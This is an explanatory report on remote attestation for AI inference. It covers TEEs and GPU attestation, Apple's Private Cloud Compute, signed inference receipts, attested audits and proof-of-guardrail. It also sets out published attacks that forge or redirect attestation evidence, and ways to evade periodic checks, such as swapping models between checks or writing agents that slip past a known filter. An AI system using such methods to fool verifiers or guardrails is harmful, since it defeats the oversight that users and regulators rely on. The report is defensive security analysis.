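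One organisation can hold several roles, but some combinations weaken the evidence. If the provider supplied the reference values and also ran the verifier, the hospital would again have to trust the provider's word, even though the evidence was signed. Some cloud companies now involve outside organisations in attestation. InfoQ (2026) reports that DigiCert, a certificate issuer, provides independent attestation for Google's confidential computing service, in addition to Google's own verification.

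### Trusted execution environments and GPUs

Measured boot on an ordinary server covers many components, including the operator's management software. An update to any of them changes the registers. The operator's administrators may still be able to read patients' notes in the server's memory.

A TEE helps with both problems. The processor encrypts the memory of the isolated area and hashes the code loaded into it, so the attestation can leave out most of the operator's other software. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a TEE as "a small, shielded, encrypted computer inside a computer". Early TEEs such as Intel's SGX protected a single process and had too little memory for most machine learning. Newer ones, including Intel's TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP and Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, protect a whole virtual machine.

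The certificate chain for TDX ends at Intel, which made the chip but doesn't run the data centre. For Nitro Enclaves, it ends at Amazon, which made the chip and runs the data centre, so a customer who is worried about Amazon itself gains little from attestation.

Large models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), which a TEE on the main processor doesn't cover. According to the chip maker NVIDIA, its Blackwell GPUs contain a private signing key that the factory fuses into the silicon and that no software can read. At start-up, a verification service checks the GPU's signed evidence together with the main processor's, because a genuine processor connected to an untrusted GPU would protect the notes only until they reached the GPU.

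This used to be slow or impossible for large models. In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues listed the lack of support for multiple GPUs as a limitation of the technology. NVIDIA now supports up to eight, and in its own tests with a 397-billion-parameter model, confidential mode reduced throughput by 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on load and input length. The check usually happens once, at start-up, so it adds no time to each answer.

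### Getting the weights into the measurement

A hash of the serving program doesn't identify the model, because the same program can load any compatible weights. The weights are usually too large to include in the software image that the hardware hashes at launch. Schnabl and colleagues, for example, transferred the model into an Amazon enclave after it had started, because Amazon's enclaves have no permanent storage.

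The usual solution is to have the measured code hash the weights. The hardware attests to a small loading program, which hashes the weights as they arrive and either extends a register with the result or includes it in the signed evidence. Anyone relying on that hash therefore has to read the loading program, or trust someone who has, to be sure that it hashes the same file it then uses.

NVIDIA describes another arrangement, in which the model's owner encrypts the weights and releases the decryption key only after the machine passes attestation. This stops an unapproved machine from running the model, but an approved machine could still run a different model unless its loading program accepts only the expected file.

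A correct hash of the weights identifies the weights file but doesn't show what calculation the system runs with it. After loading the weights, serving software may convert them to a less precise format or merge steps of the calculation to save time. Tsyrulnikov (2026) warns in *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* that the executing model can then differ numerically from the hashed one.

### Private Cloud Compute

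The best-known deployment of all this at scale is Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests from iPhones and other Apple devices that need a larger model than the device can run. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, published in 2024, describes how the device decides whether to trust a server:

1. Apple publishes the measurements of every software release in an append-only log, from which nobody can remove an entry without detection.
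2. Each server has keys rooted in its own security chip, and a certificate for them that Apple issues after inspecting the hardware.
3. The device obtains attestations from a group of servers and compares the measurements with the log.
4. The device encrypts the request so that only servers with matching measurements can decrypt it. Load balancers and other machines in between never have the keys.

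The device is both verifier and relying party, and it sends nothing if the check fails. Apple applies the same integrity protection to the model's files as to the code.

Apple is both the endorser and the reference value provider. The log makes it hard for Apple to approve bad software in secret, though it can't stop Apple from approving it. To run a special version that kept one person's requests, Apple would have to enter that version's measurements in the log, where everybody else can see them. Apple also publishes the software itself, but it allows up to 90 days after the log entry, so a release can handle requests for weeks before outsiders can examine it.

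Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let anyone with a suitable Mac check the log's consistency, download the binaries for a release and start that release in a virtual machine. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports a flaw, found with these tools, in the code that sets up the servers. Apple paid $150,000 for the discovery. Any server running that code would have passed attestation, because Apple had approved the code. But an outsider probably wouldn't have found the flaw so readily without the published software.

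Researchers can't download the hardware, so users depend on Apple's manufacturing and inspection for that part of the system. Apple photographs each server's components at high resolution before sealing it, and an outside observer monitors the checks when the server reaches the data centre. Apple also had the accounting firm Ernst & Young examine its claims about the controls on the system that provisions the servers, for the year to April 2026 (Apple, 2026).

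In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, using Intel processors with TDX, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, components that could leak user data if compromised must attest through at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so that one vendor's failure isn't enough to defeat the check. Apple also includes the host's operating system and firmware in the trusted computing base, even though a TEE is supposed to remove the need to trust them. Google's engineers Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, say that the two companies built an open-source host system so that outsiders could inspect that layer too. Apple described the service on Google's machines as a preview and said the full set of protections would be phased in over the summer.

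A provider with such a log would solve much of the hospital's naming problem if the hospital's software accepted only the release that the committee tried in March, and stopped sending notes when the provider retired that release. Apple's devices, by contrast, accept software that Apple has approved and logged, which suits people who want security fixes quickly.

### From the machine to the draft

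The evidence so far describes a machine but doesn't show that the hospital's draft came from it. A provider could attest one server and answer from another. To prevent this, the signed evidence has to include something that connects it to the answer. Attestation formats have a field for this purpose. The program chooses the field's contents, and the hardware signs them along with the measurements. In Intel's TDX, the field holds 64 bytes, which is enough for a hash or a key but not for a whole discharge summary.

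One method uses a hash. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, write it as

> d = Hash(x, r)

where x is the input and r is the response. The program inside the TEE computes d and asks the hardware for an attestation that contains it. The hospital hashes its own copies of the notes and the draft and compares the result, which won't match if anybody has changed the draft since then. Sokolov tested the same binding on the emulated TPM, with a hash of the outcome and the nonce together in the signed quote, and a substituted outcome failed the check.

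Any program can put a hash into the field, so d is only as trustworthy as the code that computed it. A program could, for example, hash a text that no model had written. The attestation also contains the program's measurement, so the verifier can rule this out if somebody has read the program's source code and confirmed that its measurement matches the one in the attestation.

In the other method, the program generates a key pair inside the TEE and puts the public key in the field. The hardware signs an attestation containing the public key once, and the program then signs each answer with the private key. A customer who has checked the attestation knows that answers with a valid signature came from a program holding that private key. Private Cloud Compute uses keys in a related way, so that only an attested server can decrypt the request. This lets the device verify the server at the time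 of the request, but Apple doesn't describe any signed record that a user could show to somebody else later.

Neither method makes the draft reproducible, as Sokolov notes, if the model chose its words partly at random.

### An attestation per answer or a signed receipt

A fresh attestation for every answer is the simpler option to reason about. The hardware signs a single document containing the measurements, the hash of the answer and the customer's nonce, if one was supplied. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, producing an attestation took about 98 milliseconds and checking it took about 5. The hospital's 200 drafts a day would wait about 20 seconds in total. A provider with a million answers a day would spend about 27 hours of machine time a day on attestations, which is manageable if it has many machines.

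Signing with an ordinary key takes well under a millisecond, so a provider with heavy traffic would rather attest a key once and then use it to sign receipts. Tsyrulnikov's draft, submitted to the internet standards body's attestation group and last revised in July 2026, defines a format for these receipts. Each receipt covers one answer and is usually under a kilobyte. It contains hashes of the request, response, model files and attestation document, along with the machine's measurements, the time and some operating details.

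The signature covers every field, but it proves only that the program put those values there. The draft sorts the fields by how anyone else could confirm them, and the hospital would do well to read a receipt the same way:

| Field in the receipt | How the hospital could confirm it |
|---|---|
| Hashes of the request and response | Hash its own copies of the notes and draft |
| Hash of the model's files | Compare with the approved reference value |
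| The customer's nonce | Compare with the nonce it sent |
| Machine measurements, hash of the attestation | Obtain the attestation document, verify it and compare |
| Model name and version, time, running time, "production" label | It can't; it has only the program's word |

The "production" label is there only so that receipts from test systems that label themselves accurately can be rejected. An earlier standard in the same family nearly included a field for a device's self-reported security level, but the working group removed it because a device's own report proves nothing about its security.

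The hashes of the request and response identify two texts, but they don't prove that the model produced one from the other. To conclude that it did, the hospital has to trust that the measured program signed only what it processed.

A receipt is also weaker evidence about time than an attestation for each answer, because the attestation behind the key usually dates from when the program started, perhaps weeks earlier. A valid receipt shows that a key belonging to an attested program signed the draft, but not that the machine was still in the attested state at the time of signing. The customer can include a nonce in each request to check that the receipt isn't an old one. An appeal board or a court that examines the receipt a year later doesn't have that assurance, because it didn't choose the nonce. It also can't tell from a set of valid receipts whether someone has withheld unfavorable ones.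 Tsyrulnikov leaves both problems to an outside log that records receipts as they arrive.

The draft forbids anyone from using a receipt's signature alone to claim that a program ran in a TEE. The verifier must obtain the attestation document, confirm that it contains the signing key, and match its measurements against those in the receipt. The verifier must also require the measurements that identify the application. On TDX these are in optional fields, so a receipt could be formally valid while covering only the underlying platform.

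For large language models, the most serious gap is that this version of the format covers only the processor's TEE, not the GPU. The draft forbids presenting a receipt as evidence about the GPU. Tsyrulnikov's company, Cyntrisec, has tested the format on a Google machine with an NVIDIA H100, but the receipt contained only the Intel processor's measurements. The full chain from receipt to hardware worked only on Amazon's enclaves, which have no GPU. For now, a provider serving a large model would have to send the GPU's evidence separately, and the customer would have to establish that both pieces of evidence were about the same machine.

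### Tying the model to its evaluation

Checking a draft's producer requires both proof of which model wrote the draft and an evaluation of that same model. Schnabl and colleagues' *Attestable Audits* links the proof to the evaluation in cases where the auditor doesn't want to reveal the test questions and the company doesn't want to reveal the model's weights.

Before the audit, the company can have a TEE convert its model to a smaller, less precise version and publish signed hashes of both. This shows that the small model came from the large one. For the audit, the company and the auditor each check the attestation of a fresh TEE. The company then sends it the encrypted model, and the auditor sends it the encrypted test code and questions. The TEE runs the tests in a sandbox, produces a single score, and publishes an attestation that links the score to the hashes of the model, the test code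 and the questions.

When customers use the model later, another TEE fetches the audit's attestation from a public log. It hashes the model that the company loads and stops if the hash doesn't match. Each answer comes with its own attestation linking the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit score. A customer who receives a terrible answer can take that attestation to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something, and the company can't plausibly claim that the answer came from another model.

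The prototype ran Llama 3.1, a small open model with 8 billion parameters, on Amazon's enclaves. Because the enclaves had no GPU and limited memory, the researchers compressed the weights to 4 bits each. They sent 500 prompts for each of three benchmarks and compared the enclave with ordinary machines:

| Set-up | Price per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Accuracy on a general knowledge test |
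|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 cores, same hourly price as the enclave | $3.01 | 3.54 | 48.6% |
| GPU, uncompressed model | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

The enclave roughly doubled the price of running on an ordinary processor, mostly because it required a larger machine. Based on the prices in the table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's summary gives 21.7 times, but that figure is for the processor without an enclave. At 1.84 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, a 400-token discharge summary would take more than three and a half minutes, compared with two seconds on the GPU.

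Most of that overhead came from the lack of a GPU rather than from attestation. The researchers guessed that using confidential GPUs might reduce it to about five times, and NVIDIA's newer measurements suggest it could be lower still, so the high overhead is probably temporary.

The conversion step is harder to accept. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a company could audit the compressed model and deploy the full one, using the attested conversion as evidence that the audit approximately holds for the full model. But the attestation proves only that the compressed model came from the full one, not that the two behave alike. In their own results, the compressed model scored several points lower on general knowledge than the full model and wrote worse summaries, although differences in the set-up account for part of the gap. A hospital that insists on its approved configuration should want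 an audit of the deployed model.

The committee's own trial would also be awkward to run this way, because the protocol needs test code that scores answers inside the sandbox, and the committee had doctors read the drafts instead. The committee could attest that the approved model wrote the drafts and have the doctors sign their verdicts, but the assessment of the drafts would still depend on the doctors.

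### Proving that a filter ran

Audits take place before deployment, whereas Jin and colleagues attest that a particular safety filter, or guardrail, processed each answer. Their method is meant for AI agents that strangers offer as online services. The developer of such an agent may advertise a well-known filter, but the user can't see whether it is switched on, and the developer doesn't want to publish the agent's prompts and code to prove it.

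In *proof-of-guardrail*, an open-source wrapper program contains the filter and its settings. All the agent's inputs and outputs pass through the wrapper, and so do any tool calls the filter covers. The trusted execution environment (TEE) measures the wrapper when it starts. The developer then loads the private agent as secret input, so the measurement doesn't include the agent. For each request, the wrapper runs the agent behind the filter and obtains an attestation containing the wrapper's measurement and the hash of the input and response. A user can build the wrapper from the public source, compute the expected measurement and check the attestation without contacting the developer.

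The researchers built this on an Amazon enclave for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use tools and reply to messages, with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as the underlying model. They tried two filters: Llama Guard 3, which classifies requests and responses as safe or unsafe, and Loki, which extracts factual claims from a response and checks them by searching the web. They also put the agent on Telegram, where users could ask it for proof in the chat.

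To test the checks, they altered a line of the filter's code 10 times, a random byte of the attestation 100 times and the response 100 times. Verification failed every time. The cryptography should catch any such change, so the result is mainly evidence that they assembled the parts correctly. They did not attack the TEE itself, and their design assumes that Amazon measures the code honestly and protects the keys.

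Each step took 25% to 38% longer inside the enclave. Llama Guard took 547 milliseconds on average instead of 421, and Loki took 20.4 seconds instead of 16.0. Times varied a great deal between requests, so these percentages are rough. The attestation added about 100 milliseconds. That is tolerable for a person waiting for a chatbot. Renting the machine cost 18.5 times as much, $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, because the enclave had to hold the filter's entire software environment in memory. The monthly cost was still only about $138, compared with $7.50.

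The filter, Llama Guard, ran outside the enclave. The wrapper called it through an outside service, as it did GPT-5.1, so the attestation covers the code that makes the call but not the weights that produced the decision. The wrapper can confirm that it has reached the genuine service, but it then depends on the service to run the requested model. This is the same problem the hospital had with model names, except that it now affects the model that checks the output instead of the one that writes it. Jin and colleagues leave users to decide whether to trust the outside services. Running the filter inside a TEE with a GPU would let the attestation cover its weights, but would cost more.

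The filter also has to be good at its job, and on their test data it wasn't especially. On unsafe content, Llama Guard had an F1 score of 0.56. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged items that really are unsafe, with recall, the share of unsafe items that the filter flags:

> F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.59 × 0.54 / (0.59 + 0.54) ≈ 0.56

Of every 100 unsafe items, the filter would catch 54 and let 46 through. It would also flag about 38 harmless ones. Loki did somewhat better at spotting false claims, with an F1 score of 0.76, but it still missed about one in five of them. Each of the 46 unsafe items could come with a valid attestation, since the filter did run on it but misclassified it.

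Those rates apply when the developer isn't trying to cheat. The filter has to be open source for users to check its measurement, so a dishonest developer can study it and write an agent whose misleading answers get past it. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that presents a valid proof while giving false advice. An agent that could run commands inside the enclave might bypass the filter altogether, so they suggest letting the developer load only prompts that can't execute. They say nobody should advertise proof-of-guardrail as proof of safety, but a developer might do so anyway.

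## How attestation evidence has been forged or redirected

By checking an attestation, the hospital's software can confirm that somebody holding a certain private key signed certain measurements. To conclude that the provider's machine is running the approved configuration, the hospital must also assume that the key has never left genuine hardware and that the hardware recorded the measurements accurately. Between October 2025 and September 2026, researchers demonstrated attacks that violate both assumptions on current server chips. Others showed that a genuine attestation can come from a different machine than the one processing the patient's notes.

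### A copied key

A TEE encrypts its memory because the memory modules sit outside the processor, where somebody could tap the connection. Intel's earlier TEEs, on desktop chips, supported 512 MB of encrypted memory and could detect altered or replayed data. To support up to a terabyte on servers, Intel dropped that detection and used deterministic encryption, which always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext. An observer can't read the data directly but can see when a value at an address repeats.

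In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed in *TEE.fail* that the repeats are enough to recover a key. They placed a recording device between the processor and the memory of an Intel server whose operating system they controlled. Earlier work had estimated that such equipment cost about $170,000, but they built theirs for less than $1,000 from parts that hobbyists can buy second-hand. From a single signing operation, they recovered the key that Intel machines use to certify their own attestation keys. The server had all its security updates, and Intel's verification gave it the fully trusted status "UpToDate".

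Anyone with that key can sign any measurements on any computer, even one without a TEE. A provider could run any model and still send the hospital a quote that passed every check.

The researchers also got past NVIDIA's attestation without extracting the key from any GPU, by presenting an attestation from a GPU in another computer as their own. Only the processor's evidence could have tied the GPU to the right machine, and the researchers could now forge that evidence. They ran two applications this way, including a chat interface for a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's check while running with no protection, which SecurityWeek also reported.

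On AMD's newest server chips, the team extracted a different kind of key, which an ordinary program was using to sign data inside a protected virtual machine. This is a less serious breach than stealing a manufacturer's key, but signed receipts depend on this kind of key. If an attacker copied the key that signs the hospital's receipts, the attestation would remain genuine, but the attacker could sign a receipt for any text.

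### Hardware that signs a false measurement

*Fabricked* is an attack on AMD's SEV-SNP that requires no stolen key or equipment. AMD's processors contain a small security processor that sets up the TEE and signs its attestations. At start-up, this processor fills in a table recording which virtual machine owns each part of memory, and the hardware later checks the table to block forbidden access. The motherboard's firmware sets up part of the routing that carries data around the chip. Cloud operators control this firmware, so AMD's design treats it as untrusted.

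*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) found that malicious firmware could misdirect the security processor's writes, so that the table meant to protect memory from the machine's operator was never properly filled in. The security processor didn't check that the routing was locked. It completed the start-up and reported success, and the operator could then change memory that should have been protected.

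The researchers used this in two ways:

- They started an altered virtual machine and replaced its recorded measurement with that of an approved one. The security processor then signed the false value with its genuine key. This worked every time.
- They switched on a debugging mode in a virtual machine that had already passed attestation, which let the operator read and change its memory. An attestation would normally reveal this mode, but the machine had attested only at the beginning. Over 1,006 trials, the switch took an average of 1.59 milliseconds.

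The debugging attack would be especially bad for the hospital. The model the committee approved would really have started, and the evidence would have been true when the hospital checked it, but the operator could then have read the doctors' notes or altered the drafts as the model wrote them.

Schlüter and colleagues tested only AMD's Zen 5 generation. They reported the attack to AMD in August 2025, and AMD published fixes for Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5 in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. In September, XCA's *Mior* (2026) described another software-only attack on the same routing system. This attack passes the security processor's start-up checks and also produces valid attestation reports with false contents.

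Intel's chips have not been shown to be safer on this point. Schlüter and colleagues wanted to test Intel's equivalent mechanism but gave up because it is proprietary and undocumented. They cite a review in which Google's security researchers found no weakness to malicious firmware in Intel's TDX but complained about the missing documentation. Intel and Microsoft reviewed a later version of TDX, examining 29 possible lines of attack and confirming six vulnerabilities. Three of them let an attacker break TDX's central guarantee, either by forging attestation data or by taking over its trusted software completely.

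### Memory that is out of date

A nonce shows that a quote is new, but not that the memory holding the measurement is up to date. TDX and SEV-SNP encrypt memory without checking that a value read back is the last one written. If a write is lost, the old value still decrypts properly, and the processor uses it.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses a small circuit board between the processor and a memory module to drop chosen writes. The parts cost $159 per board in a batch of ten, excluding labour and design research. The attacker needs control of the server's software and brief physical access once to install the board, and can do the rest remotely.

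On Intel TDX, the researchers launched their own virtual machine and replaced its recorded measurement with that of a legitimate program. TDX then signed the false measurement on request. This worked in both TDX's default mode and its stronger, optional integrity mode. In the default mode, they could also read other customers' virtual machines and switch them into debugging mode, then restore the original data so that nothing looked wrong. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the effect on AMD was more limited.

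The board used in the DDRop attack is harder to notice than earlier devices. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) explains that it runs at full speed, whereas attackers using *TEE.fail*'s method had to slow the memory down to suit their second-hand equipment. But the signing key stays inside the chip, so an attacker can use the board to forge a measurement only on a machine where it is installed, while a copied key works from anywhere.

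### Genuine evidence from another machine

Even if the provider's chips are sound and nobody has tampered with them, the hospital still has to know that the evidence came from the machine at the other end of its connection. Web connections use a protocol called TLS, which sets up encryption and checks the server's identity with a certificate. In attested TLS, the server also sends attestation evidence, often during connection setup.

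*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) found that the protocols it examined had replaced the identity check with attestation. The hospital's software could verify that some server is running the approved program in a TEE, but not whose server it is. An attacker on the network could therefore divert the connection to any other server that runs the same program in a TEE. An attacker who has broken one such TEE anywhere can divert connections meant for the others to it, though diversion might be harmless if every TEE were sound.

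A relay attack works even when the protocol checks who owns the server. The server's evidence usually includes a temporary key it made for the connection. An attacker who gets that key can obtain genuine evidence from the server and present it as their own in a separate connection with the hospital. The hospital's software accepts the evidence and encrypts the patient's notes for the attacker.

Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, summarise a paper accepted for the security conference ESORICS 2026. The researchers used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks, to analyse seven ways of tying evidence to a connection during set-up. These included using the server's key, numbers chosen by the client, and combinations of these. None of the seven guaranteed that the evidence came from the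 machine holding the keys to the actual conversation.

The official vulnerability entry, NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, covers one affected product, Cocos AI, a system for running AI inside TEEs. It adds that the attacker must first extract the temporary key, either through physical access or by exploiting information that leaks from the processor. Alternatively, according to Sardar (2026), someone else may have the key because the attested program received it from outside. Network access alone is therefore not enough for the attack, but a single leaked short-lived key allows a convincing impersonation.

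Other companies had built on the same approach. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) names Meta's Private Processing, which handles AI requests from WhatsApp, and Edgeless Systems' Contrast. In September 2026, Sardar and colleagues still considered Contrast and Meta's AI system vulnerable.

They also conclude from severity scores that attested TLS is among the weakest links in the field, because the Cocos AI flaw scored 7.5 out of 10 and *Fabricked* only 5.9. The scores are a poor basis for that conclusion, since *TEE.fail*, which lets an attacker forge any Intel attestation from any computer, has no score. Intel and AMD don't count it as a vulnerability in their products.

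### The dispute over physical access

A threat model states which attackers a system is meant to withstand. After the *TEE.fail* research, Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) stated that physical attacks of this type remained outside the company's threat model. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gave the same reason for planning no mitigations. Both companies responded to *DDRop* in the same way. *Fabricked* fell within AMD's threat model because AMD had promised protection from malicious firmware, and AMD fixed it.

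The companies' position is consistent with their technical documents, which had already excluded such attacks. But customers buy these products partly to hide their computations from the cloud provider, which has physical access to the machines. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) also describes this use.

Whether the exclusion is reasonable depends on what the attacker can reach:

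| Attack | Control of the server's software | Physical access | Cost of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TEE.fail* | Needed | Needed | Under $1,000 |
| *Fabricked* | Needed, including the motherboard's firmware | Not needed | None |
| *DDRop* | Needed | One brief visit | $159 in parts |
| TLS relay | Depends on how the attacker gets the key | Possibly, to get the key | Depends on how the attacker gets the key |

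For a company that rents a virtual machine from a large cloud and worries about the other customers on the same server, leaving physical attacks out of the threat model adds very little risk. Those customers control only their own virtual machines. They can't replace the motherboard's firmware or bring a circuit board into the data centre. Attestation remains useful evidence for this company as long as the cloud operator guards its buildings and installs updates.

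If the provider owns its servers, it has administrator accounts, physical access to the hardware and as much time as it needs. The hospital wants to know whether this provider is secretly using a cheaper model, and a provider answering a million requests a day could recover $1,000 very quickly by making that switch. The vendors' exclusion leaves out the attacker the hospital is worried about, which is the provider itself. The attestation would still catch an accidental change or a dishonest employee without access to the hardware, but it would not be strong evidence that the company was honest. The problem is worse when the owner is a foreign government and the verifier is its rival.

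The hospital is much better off if the provider rents its servers from Google or Microsoft, because the provider's staff can't reach the hardware and would need the cloud company's help to use *TEE.fail* or *DDRop*. The hospital should therefore ask who physically holds the servers, which attestation doesn't normally show.

Some blockchain networks rely on TEEs in a very risky setting. Chuang and colleagues point out that these networks often let anybody join with a machine in any location, as long as it presents a trusted attestation. BuilderNet, one of the systems whose guarantees they broke, processes millions of dollars each month. Another network, Secret, shared a single master key among all its machines, so extracting the key from one machine exposed everything on the network.

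De Meulemeester and colleagues list threats that remain even when the cloud company is honest: rogue technicians and contractors, tampering with memory modules during shipping, and access that a government compels by law.

### Why a signature can't reveal a copied key

To check a signature, a verifier computes

> Verify(public key, message, signature)

and gets the answer "valid" or "invalid". The result depends only on those three values, so it can't show whether the signer was an Intel chip or a laptop with a copy of the chip's key. Copying a key also doesn't disable the original. The machine it came from goes on producing good attestations, and an honest owner would have no reason to suspect anything. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes this as a sharp limit on a scheme from the company OPAQUE, which releases the decryption key for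 a model's weights only to machines that pass attestation.

When a key has been copied, the manufacturer usually revokes it by adding its certificate to a published list, and any verifier that consults the list then rejects the key's signatures. OPAQUE's scheme checks for revocation before it releases anything. The hospital's verifier would need to do the same, and it would have to stop sending notes if it couldn't obtain a current list, because otherwise an attacker could defeat revocation by blocking the download.

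A stolen key can be revoked only after someone discovers the theft. Researchers who extract a key announce it, but a provider cheating its customers would keep quiet. The same chip appearing to work in two places at once would be a clue, but verifiers would have to compare their records to notice it.

The manufacturer also has to decide how many keys to revoke. Revoking a stolen key stops whoever stole it, but every other machine with the same memory encryption remains open to the same method. Revoking the keys of all those machines would cut off thousands that were never compromised. Their customers would have had few alternatives, since Chuang and colleagues reported that their results affected nearly every server TEE on sale at the time.

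A stolen key also makes old records hard to verify. Suppose Intel revoked a stolen key in October and a court wanted to examine a receipt from June. The court could not tell an honest receipt from a forged one with a false date, much as Nikon's revocation made honest photographs as unprovable as fake ones. The outside log that Tsyrulnikov relies on would help here too, because the court could accept receipts logged before the theft, if somebody knew when the theft happened.

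Verifiers could respond to *Fabricked* by refusing evidence from old firmware, since there was no copied key to revoke. Sardar and colleagues note that AMD derives each chip's signing key partly from the version of its trusted software, so a verifier can reject signatures associated with a vulnerable version and accept the same chip once its owner updates the software.

### What each remedy restores

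AMD's patches for *Fabricked* let the security processor set up its protections again, and therefore report accurately, on machines that have installed them. The hospital has to require the new version in its reference values, or a dishonest provider could keep the old one. *Mior* showed within months that fixing one flaw in the routing doesn't rule out another. Patches also can't repair the memory encryption. Intel has indicated that an update to existing processors can't change it, and *DDRop* has no simple software fix either.

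Better memory protection would require new chips. Encrypting the same data differently each time would remove the repeats that Chuang and colleagues used to recover keys, and a freshness check would let the processor detect a missing write. Together, these protections would make the vendors' assumption much more reasonable even when the owner can reach the memory, though an attacker skilled enough to open the processor might still get through. Chuang and colleagues think providing them for a terabyte of memory needs more research.

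To counter redirected connections, Sardar and colleagues recommend requesting evidence after the connection is set up and having that evidence include a value derived from the secret shared by the connection's two ends. The company Privasys moved to this method in September 2026. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes TLSLatch, a tool that uses a similar method and requires no changes to existing services' applications or certificates. This approach restores the link between the evidence and the machine receiving the notes, but an attacker could still forge the evidence itself.

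Location evidence is meant to show that a machine sits in a guarded data centre. Chuang and colleagues report that some services now check for this, and that others are listing individual processors known to be in secure places. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes proving which organisation holds the machine, arguing that a diverted connection is dangerous mainly when it leads to hardware that somebody can tamper with. Such evidence restores the condition that Intel and AMD assumed, that a trustworthy operator controls physical access. The hospital could use it to confirm that its provider rents from Google, but the hospital would then have to trust Google.

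If the verifier can't trust the owner or anyone the owner chooses, somebody has to inspect the hardware. Inspectors could look for added circuit boards, as Apple does by photographing its servers' components before sealing them. But De Meulemeester and colleagues' board takes minutes to install, so an inspection in March is weak evidence about the machine's state in July unless seals or cameras cover the months between. Inspectors also can't tell from a clean machine whether somebody copied its key the year before.

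## Checking again after start-up

Even on sound hardware, attestation checks the machine at only one moment, but the hospital relies on the result for as long as the machine keeps running. NVIDIA calls the check "typically a one-time startup event", so if somebody changes the serving program an hour later, nothing triggers another check.

Security researchers call this the time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) problem. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon, 2020) gives the example of sensors that measure a city's electricity use. An attacker installs software that reports false readings, then puts the approved software back just before the daily check, so every check passes. Similarly, the hospital's provider could run the approved model at the hour of the check and a cheaper one for the rest of the day.

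### How long a change can go unseen

Suppose a verifier checks the machine every *T* seconds and detects any change present during a check. If somebody makes a lasting change at a random moment, the wait until the next check is equally likely to be anything between 0 and *T*, so the average delay is *T*/2 and the longest is *T*.

A temporary change can escape altogether. If it lasts *d* seconds, and *d* is less than *T*, a check catches it only if it begins within the last *d* seconds before that check. The chance of this is

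> *d* / *T*

For the hospital's 200 drafts a day, spread evenly around the clock, this gives:

| Time between checks | Average delay for a lasting change | Drafts affected, average and worst | Chance of catching a 10-minute change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 12 hours | 100 and 200 | 0.7% |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | about 4 and 8 | 17% |
| 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes | about 1 and 2 | 67% |

An hourly check of the prompt's hash would have found Grok's unauthorized prompt by 4:15 in the morning at the latest.

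The formula fails against an attacker who knows the schedule. If checks happen on the hour, the attacker can make a change at one minute past and undo it at one minute to, with no chance of detection. The formula would give a 97% chance of detecting a 58-minute change made at a random time.

Unpredictable check times take that advantage away. Suppose the checks still average one an hour, but each moment is as likely as any other to bring one, however recent the last check was. The chance of at least one check during the change is then

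> 1 − e^(−*d*/*T*)

which is 62% for the 58-minute change, whenever the attacker starts. A ten-minute change has only a 15% chance of detection, but an attacker who repeats it every day for a month has a 99% chance of being caught at least once. The price is that a lasting change now waits an hour on average instead of half an hour, and about one gap in twenty is longer than three hours.

Random timing also works only if the attacker can't detect the check before it starts. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon point out that malicious software could erase itself as soon as it detected an attestation request arriving over the network.

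### Repeated quotes and file measurement

A verifier that requests a new TPM quote every minute will get the same boot measurements with a fresh signature, because requesting a quote does not make the machine measure anything again.

Linux can keep adding measurements after boot. Its Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) hashes files as programs open or run them, under a policy the administrator sets. It extends a TPM register with each hash and adds an entry to a log. Keylime, an open-source system, repeatedly requests signed quotes and compares them with reference values. If an administrator replaced the serving program and restarted it, IMA would record the new file's hash and Keylime would find the mismatch at its next request.

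This combination catches some changes that somebody has already undone. Software can't remove a value from the register, so an unapproved program that ran for ten minutes leaves a trace there until the machine restarts. The *d*/*T* calculation is therefore too pessimistic for files that IMA measures, as long as the verifier also detects restarts.

But IMA measures a file when a program reads it. It doesn't detect later changes to the copy in memory, and it covers a model's weights only if the policy includes them. Sokolov notes that not all deployments today commit to the engineering needed to measure the model. Weights that arrive over the network and go straight into memory may never exist as a file on the machine.

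Sokolov describes Keylime as the closest existing system to the scheme in the paper, but gives no timings for it or for IMA. Hashing the weights probably takes the most time. The 397-billion-parameter model in NVIDIA's tests takes up about 400 GB, so at an assumed 2 GB per second, hashing it would take more than three minutes at each load. The later quotes cover only short register values, so the model's size doesn't affect how long they take.

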